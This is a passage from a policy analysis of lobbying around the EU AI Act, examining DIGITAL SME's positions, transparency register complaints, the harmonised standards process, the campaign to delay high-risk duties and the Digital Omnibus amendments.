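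Techzine's *Big tech 'shadow lobbying' under fire in European Parliament* shows that the MEPs' letter was about campaigns against the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, not the AI Act. The MEPs called it "outrageous" that groups claimed to represent SMEs while promoting their funders' interests, and asked for an investigation. After discussing the letter, DIGITAL SME described a "noticeable effort" by Big Tech lobby groups to keep general-purpose AI out of the AI Act, but named no shell organisation that had taken part.

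In October 2022 the three MEPs filed nine complaints with the EU's Transparency Register, the database in which lobbyists declare their clients and spending. Lomas (2022), in *Big Tech and industry lobby groups accused in EU transparency complaints*, collected replies from most of the eight companies and groups named:

- Google said it declared its sponsorships openly, including its partnership with the Connected Commerce Council, a small-business group based in Washington.
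- Amazon said it had not asked the Council to lobby on any European law and did not work with it in Europe. The Council lists both Amazon and Google as corporate partners in the United States.
- The Connected Commerce Council said the Register had closed an earlier inquiry into it in June 2022, to the Register's satisfaction.
- Allied for Startups said its members, more than 40 start-up associations, voted on its priorities every year.
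- SME Connect said it was a network of more than 27 organisations, with a separate group, Friends of SMEs, for "supportive large companies".
- CCIA Europe and IAB Europe, an online advertising association, said they had only joined some public actions of a campaign called Targeting Startups.
- Meta had not replied when the article appeared.

The MEPs wanted the companies to lose their access to Parliament if the Register upheld the complaints. The Transparency Register Management Board's *Annual report on the functioning of the Transparency Register 2022* gives the outcomes of that year's complaints without naming the cases. The Register received 65 complaints and accepted 55. It closed 44 of these after the organisations cooperated, usually by correcting their entries, and was still investigating the other 11 at the end of the year. It imposed no penalties in 2022. Because the cases are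 unnamed, the figures do not show whether the MEPs' accusations were correct.

The accusation fits some of the groups better than others. Transparency International EU's *MEP-led lobby organisations* lists Meta, Google and Amazon among SME Connect's declared members, although SME Connect claims to take no coordinated positions on legislation. LobbyControl lists Allied for Startups as funded by American technology companies. But if Allied for Startups' members do vote on its priorities each year, it has a more direct mandate than DIGITAL SME had for its position on AI, which rested on a focus group and an elected board. The associations that fought hardest over foundation models in late 2023, including DIGITALEUROPE, DOT Europe and CCIA Europe, did so under their own names. DIGITALEUROPE made a misleading argument about small firms, but it did not present itself as a small-business group.

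### DIGITAL SME under the same test

DIGITAL SME passes the simplest part of the test, since SOMO describes it as taking no money from Big Tech. But SOMO is not a neutral source, because it and DIGITAL SME both oppose the big technology companies. SOMO worked with Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl on research into those companies' lobbying networks, and DIGITAL SME's secretary general, Sebastiano Toffaletti, supplied a comment for the resulting report, Corporate Europe Observatory's *Uncovering Big Tech's hidden network*. SOMO's description may still be true, but accounts listing the association's funders would be better evidence.

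DIGITAL SME's link with the Coalition for App Fairness resembles what it criticises in others. The coalition says it represents "all innovators", from start-ups to first-time creators, but its larger founders have their own commercial disputes with Apple and Google over app store fees. These founders also include Match Group, the owner of Tinder. When the partnership began in 2021, the two organisations agreed to develop "joint advocacy positions" (European DIGITAL SME Alliance, *DIGITAL SME and Coalition for App Fairness partner*). DIGITAL SME later became a full member, and the coalition's *Thousands of European Small Businesses and App Developers Join CAF* presented this as thousands of small businesses joining the movement.

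This alliance differed from a front group in two important ways. Both sides announced it publicly, and DIGITAL SME had been involved in the Google Android competition case since 2016, four years before the coalition existed. The coalition's campaign also did not concern AI models, although Google, one of its two main targets, develops them.

Its members' own interests are a better reason for caution. Firms that rent models save money if the developers do more of the compliance work, and firms that develop small models would have been exempt under the December proposal. Hardly any member was likely to pay for the rules the association requested. Its large opponents would have paid, and would probably have raised their prices to recover some of the cost, a possibility DIGITAL SME did not discuss. The association also has an interest in good relations with the EU institutions. European DIGITAL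 SME Alliance's *European Digital Innovators Club* describes its club for individual companies, which offers a voice in Brussels and help with forming consortia for EU funding. These interests do not refute the association's argument about where the missing information lies, but its claim to be protecting fundamental rights deserves the same scrutiny as DIGITALEUROPE's concern for firms with 50 employees.

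### Lobbying budgets

The two sides had very different resources. The digital industry's declared spending on EU lobbying rose from €97 million a year in 2021 to €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025, according to a count by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl reported in *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (Stieffatre, 2025). Meta alone spent €10 million, about seven times DIGITAL SME's gross margin for all its activities in 2024. OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral had recently begun lobbying in Brussels. DIGITALEUROPE was among the ten biggest spenders, according to The Brussels Times' *Big Tech lobby spending hits new record in Brussels, claims report*. The number of full-time technology lobbyists rose from 699 in 2023 to 890, according to Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*.

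These sums cover everything from telecoms to consumer law, so they do not show what anyone spent on the AI Act. They also rely on what lobbyists declare. In 2022 the two watchdogs gave the Transparency Register a list of 431 entries they found suspicious, and only 3% turned out to be correct. Those entries were not a random sample, but the result is a reason to treat the totals as approximate.

DIGITAL SME has built a campaign on this research but has not always been careful with it. Its undated page *Uncovering Big Tech Lobbying* puts the spending of the top ten companies at €40 million and says that over 20% of participants in Commission workshops on technology regulation "failed to disclose their industry affiliations". The second claim appears to come from the watchdogs' study of workshops on the Digital Markets Act in March 2024. But SOMO, which took part in that study, says that one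 in five registered participants had links to the large platforms under discussion, which could include people who disclosed those links.

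## Standards, the code of practice and the campaign to delay high-risk duties

The AI Act leaves most of the technical detail of its high-risk duties to European standards. Those standards will largely determine how much work compliance takes for the ten-person CV company. They were late, and from 2025 DIGITAL SME argued that the duties should therefore be postponed.

### How a harmonised standard is made

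1. The Commission sends a request to the European standards organisations. For the AI Act it turned to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies. It made its first request in May 2023 and replaced it two years later with the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which lists ten subjects, among them risk management, data quality, cybersecurity and conformity assessment.
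2. A committee writes the draft. CEN and CENELEC set up theirs, Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), in June 2021. National standards bodies appoint the experts, who work in smaller groups. Seven Commission officials follow the work and explain the law, but they neither draft nor vote.
3. The draft goes to public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national standards body.
4. The national bodies hold a formal vote, and CEN and CENELEC ratify and publish the standard.
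5. The Commission checks the standard against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal. Only then does a company that follows it gain the presumption of compliance. Parliament or a member state can still object.

The 2025 request set a deadline of 31 August that year, ten weeks after the request was issued. In October CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures to have the standards ready by the end of 2026, as described in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish the six most delayed drafts. If the enquiry on a draft went well, the national bodies would skip the formal vote, and the experts would deal with any comments in the next version.

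That shortcut puts small firms at a disadvantage. CEN and CENELEC share working documents only within the committee, so a company without an expert there normally first sees a draft at the enquiry. If it then points out that a test is unaffordable, the first edition may still be published with the test unchanged.

### Who has time to write standards

To influence a draft earlier, the CV company would need its national standards body to appoint one of the company's ten people. That person would then have to follow JTC 21 for years, travel to some of its meetings and learn how standards fit together. The European Commission acknowledged in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that long procedures, the cost of taking part and a lack of standards expertise hold back even the stakeholder organisations it funds.

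DIGITAL SME had objected in 2021 that larger companies dominate the development of standards and that many of the resulting standards are impractical for SMEs. Small Business Standards (SBS) made the same complaint in its *SBS reply to the Artificial Intelligence Act consultation* (2021). It added that the Commission's estimate of €5,000 to €7,000 for certification covered the audit but not the consultants and staff time needed to prepare for it. The SBS paper credits DIGITAL SME with the detailed comments, so it is not independent support for DIGITAL SME's position.

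SBS also wanted companies to get the standards free of charge. The EU's Court of Justice moved some way towards this in March 2024, when it ruled that an overriding public interest justifies disclosing harmonised standards. The Commission accepts that the ruling covers standards it has cited in the Official Journal, but not drafts or minutes.

SBS is DIGITAL SME's main route into JTC 21. EU law gives it a recognised role in standardisation, alongside organisations for consumers, workers and the environment, and the Commission pays it about €1.65 million a year for work on all kinds of standards. In JTC 21 it convenes Working Group 2, which drafts the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. It also started the committee's task group on inclusiveness with ETUC, the European trade union confederation. DIGITAL SME's own Focus Group AI, which had more than 150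 members in 2021, can pass small firms' comments to SBS.

A small company can therefore be heard without sending anyone to a meeting, but only through two intermediaries. A convenor steers a group towards consensus and cannot dictate the text, so holding the post does not disprove the complaint about large companies. DIGITAL SME's closest partner was nevertheless leading the group responsible for some of the late standards, although nothing suggests that SBS caused the delay.

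It is hard to check whether large companies dominate JTC 21. Corporate Europe Observatory told the Ombudsman that they do, and the Commission replied that it had no official statistics. The committee's online membership list shows which national body appointed an expert, but not who employs them. In a survey that the inclusiveness group launched in March 2025, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. The Commission gave no separate figure for SMEs. Some of the independents may be consultants with large clients, and Corporate Europe Observatory wanted consultants to disclose whom they represent.

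### What the Commission took from DIGITAL SME's comments

The European Commission's *Draft Standardisation Request* (2022) already covered quality management, conformity assessment and auditing. In its comments on the draft, *AI Standardisation Requests*, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance warned that some tests might be possible only in theory, or only with larger datasets than a small firm could obtain. It wanted CEN and CENELEC to consider what assessments would cost SMEs, publish those costs, report on SME participation, and consult SBS and the Focus Group AI on drafts. In a companion statement, *AI Standardisation Request*, the association supported a fund to bring more SMEs into the committees and asked the experts to adapt existing standards instead of writing new ones.

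The final request meets some of these demands. CEN and CENELEC must give "appropriate consideration" to the characteristics and costs of SMEs, particularly in quality management and conformity assessment, and must report how they have helped SMEs take part. They do not have to publish what an assessment costs, so it will be difficult to show that a standard is too expensive. The request also does not create a fund or require consultation with the two groups, although the Commission has separately paid for activities to help SMEs and civil society participate. The overlap in wording does not prove that DIGITAL SME was responsible for these provisions.

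The association had less success on the reuse of existing standards. The Commission examined ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI in an organisation, and found it unsuitable for Article 17 because its concept of risk and its overall aim differ from the Act's. Firms that already follow the ISO standard therefore face extra work. Still, the Commission had good reason to refuse, since under the Act risk means the probability and severity of harm, including harm to the people a system assesses. A company could be well managed under the ISO standard and still treat job applicants unfairly.

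Time may be a bigger problem than fees. For *European AI Standards*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 organisations that develop AI, including Mistral and the defence company Helsing. According to *Making digital regulation work*, the study's summary on the OECD's AI site, putting a single standard into practice can take 6 to 12 months. CEN and CENELEC were planning about 35 standards. A company will not need them all and can work on several at once, but many were due in late 2025 or early 2026, less than a year before the high-risk duties were to begin in August 2026.

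### The report of October 2025

DIGITAL SME published a report on the delays on 22 October 2025, as MLex's *AI Act’s enforcement is behind schedule, European Digital SME Alliance says* (2025) recorded. Its secretary general set out the main findings in an op-ed the next day, Toffaletti (2025), in *Why delaying AI Act enforcement is essential for European SMEs*:

- CEN and CENELEC had published 15 of 45 planned standards, and the Commission had cited none.
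- Only Spain had a regulatory sandbox ready by May 2025, and it was not fully tested. Denmark, France and Luxembourg planned to adapt existing ones, while ten member states had not even proposed the necessary legislation.
- Eight of the 27 member states had clearly designated the authorities that would supervise the market.

The figure of 15 standards published by October 2025 overstates the progress made. The first standard written to support the Act did not appear until July 2026, so those 15 must have been background or international standards, which could not give a company the presumption of compliance. The Act also did not "mandate" 45 standards, although the association said it did in a joint letter with the same figures. The Commission requested work on ten subjects and left the number of standards to CEN and CENELEC.

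In the same letter, the association called harmonised standards the "only clear path" to showing compliance. The standards are voluntary, so the CV company could document and test its tool without them. But it would then have to persuade the authorities that its own methods were good enough, and might have to redo the work once the standards came out. The lack of standards was more serious for makers of some biometric systems, who can avoid an outside assessment only by following them.

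Toffaletti also complained that the EU project supporting the sandboxes would not deliver its final guidance until July 2026. He did not name the project, but it is almost certainly EUSAiR. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *AI Act compliance made easier* lists the association among EUSAiR's partners. The delay was real, but the op-ed should have disclosed this connection.

### Two requests for delay

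In the op-ed, Toffaletti asked for a delay for SMEs only, with the high-risk duties applying to them no earlier than six months after all the relevant standards, sandboxes and guidance were working. The joint letter, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Help Europe Lead in AI*, asked the Commission to postpone enforcement for everyone until at least August 2027, and in any case until six months after the tools were ready, "with particular consideration for SMEs".

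The association's argument supports the first request much better than the second. It wrote in the letter that large technology companies could absorb the uncertainty with their compliance teams and legal budgets, yet it asked for extra time for them too. Neither request had an end date. Since each member state has to arrange its own sandbox, one slow government could have delayed the duties across the EU.

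Larger companies had asked for a delay months earlier. On 3 July 2025 nearly 50 chief executives called for a two-year "clock-stop", according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. The European AI Champions initiative, a coalition of 110 companies, was behind their letter. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the heads of more than 30 start-ups had signed a separate letter that week, describing the Act as a "rushed ticking time bomb". The chief executives wanted to delay the rules for general-purpose models as well as those for high-risk systems. DIGITAL SME never asked for a delay to the general-purpose rules.

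Civil society groups responded on 9 July with EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025). EDRi is a network of digital rights organisations, and the signatories included BEUC, the European consumer organisation. According to Agence Europe's *EDRi, BEUC and over 40 associations urge European Commission not to simplify*, they argued that even limited changes could roll back fundamental rights and undermine legal certainty, and that no credible evidence showed the changes were needed.

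DIGITAL SME's October figures reasonably answer the point about evidence, at least for a short delay, but not the point about rights. While the duties are on hold, an applicant rejected by a faulty CV tool has no assurance under the Act that anyone tested it for bias, and the fact that the tool's maker was waiting for a standard does not help the applicant.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025. According to Strategma (2025), the plan was close to DIGITAL SME's. The start of the high-risk duties would depend on whether standards and other support were available, and could be delayed by at most 16 months. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Digital Omnibus* welcomed the delay as one of several "small but meaningful steps". It gave more space to industrial policy, including a preference for European suppliers in public procurement,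 because simpler rules would not reduce Europe's dependence on imported digital services.

Parliament and the Council replaced the condition with fixed dates. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the high-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The delay is 16 months for the first group and a year for the second. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), six days before the first group's original deadline.

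| | Who gets the delay | When the duties begin |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, July 2025 | All companies, including model providers | After a two-year stop |
| Toffaletti's op-ed, October 2025 | SMEs | Six months after the tools are ready |
| DIGITAL SME's joint letter | All providers of high-risk systems | Six months after the tools are ready, and not before August 2027 |
| Digital Omnibus, July 2026 | All providers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

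Like DIGITAL SME, the legislators gave late standards and late national authorities as their reasons. Many others had pointed to these problems, so the similarity is weak evidence of the association's influence. Fixed dates let companies plan, but they remove the safeguard Toffaletti wanted, because the duties will now begin whether or not the tools are ready.

The amendment lets all SMEs set up a simplified quality management system. The original Act gave this option only to microenterprises, which have fewer than ten staff, so the CV company, with exactly ten, did not qualify.

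Other industry groups got less than they asked for. DIGITALEUROPE's *Omnibus joint industry letter* (March 2026) called for moving all sectors with their own product safety laws out of the Act's direct requirements, but the legislators moved only machinery. DIGITALEUROPE again cited the €319,000 estimate for an SME's initial costs, but corrected two of the faults in its 2023 statement by writing "up to" and specifying a high-risk system.

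The delay will also last longer for some products than the dates suggest. If a company puts a high-risk system on the market before the duties begin, it can keep selling that type of system without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. A CV tool launched in November 2027 could stay outside the rules for years, although data protection law would still apply. The later date extends this exemption to systems launched during the extra 16 months, which strengthens the civil society groups' case.

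### The standards at the end of 2026

On 12 July 2026, CEN and CENELEC adopted the first standard for the Act, which covers quality management and came from the working group that SBS convenes. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) called it "the first harmonized European standard" for the Act, but the standard gave no presumption of compliance until the Commission cited it on 14 October, a date recorded in Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The standard gives the CV company a recognised way to meet Article 17, but the company still needs standards for data, accuracy and most of its other duties.

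Several more drafts went to public enquiry in May 2026, including CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, on cybersecurity, is forecast for publication in January 2027, and its *prEN 18229-1*, on logging, for 30 May 2027, according to their catalogue entries. Both dates fall after the end-of-2026 target.

If the logging standard appears on time, companies will have the six months Toffaletti said they needed to study it before December 2027. The Commission took about three months to cite the first standard after its adoption. If it takes as long again, companies will have only three months with the presumption of conformity in place, and the joint letter's formula would have started the duties in March 2028. Any further delay would leave small firms in the position DIGITAL SME described in 2025.

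### The code of practice and the case for treating the two groups differently

The basic duties of model providers have applied since August 2025, and the Omnibus did not postpone them. Many providers show that they meet these duties by following the voluntary GPAI Code of Practice, which Commission-appointed experts began drafting in September 2024. The code matters to downstream firms because it affects how providers document their models.

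Other groups also lobbied on the Code. In April 2025 twelve digital associations complained that the third draft still contained too many reporting obligations, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. Allied for Startups and Bitkom, Germany's main digital industry association, both signed the letter, *A CoP that works for Europe* (2025). That summer Euronews (2025) reported that Google and other companies wanted a grace period to comply with the Code.

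The European DIGITAL SME Alliance does not appear to have published a position on the Code of Practice, though it may have contributed in private. It summarised a joint letter by European technology companies about the Act's secondary legislation, the detailed rules that follow a law, but the summary does not mention the Code, has no date and names none of the other signatories. The signatories complained that rushed discussions favoured large firms over smaller innovators, asked for transparency about who had contributed, and opposed stricter burdens on European companies than on foreign competitors. The association's public silence on the Code is surprising because it had campaigned hard for duties on model developers, and much of the practical detail was settled in the Code.

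Strict rules for model providers can be consistent with a delay for downstream firms. The CV company depends on the developer's documentation, so it makes sense for the developer's duties to start first. The association's older argument about money and expertise supports the same order. These arguments support the op-ed's request but not the joint letter's, which would also have given more time to a large company selling a recruitment tool built on its own model.

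The Omnibus also delays Article 25's rules on written contracts with model suppliers, which small firms wanted. The CV company can already use the documentation that Article 53 requires, but it cannot insist on a contract under Article 25 until December 2027, when its own duties begin. DIGITAL SME could have asked for suppliers' duties under Article 25 to apply earlier, but it did not do so in the op-ed or the joint letter.
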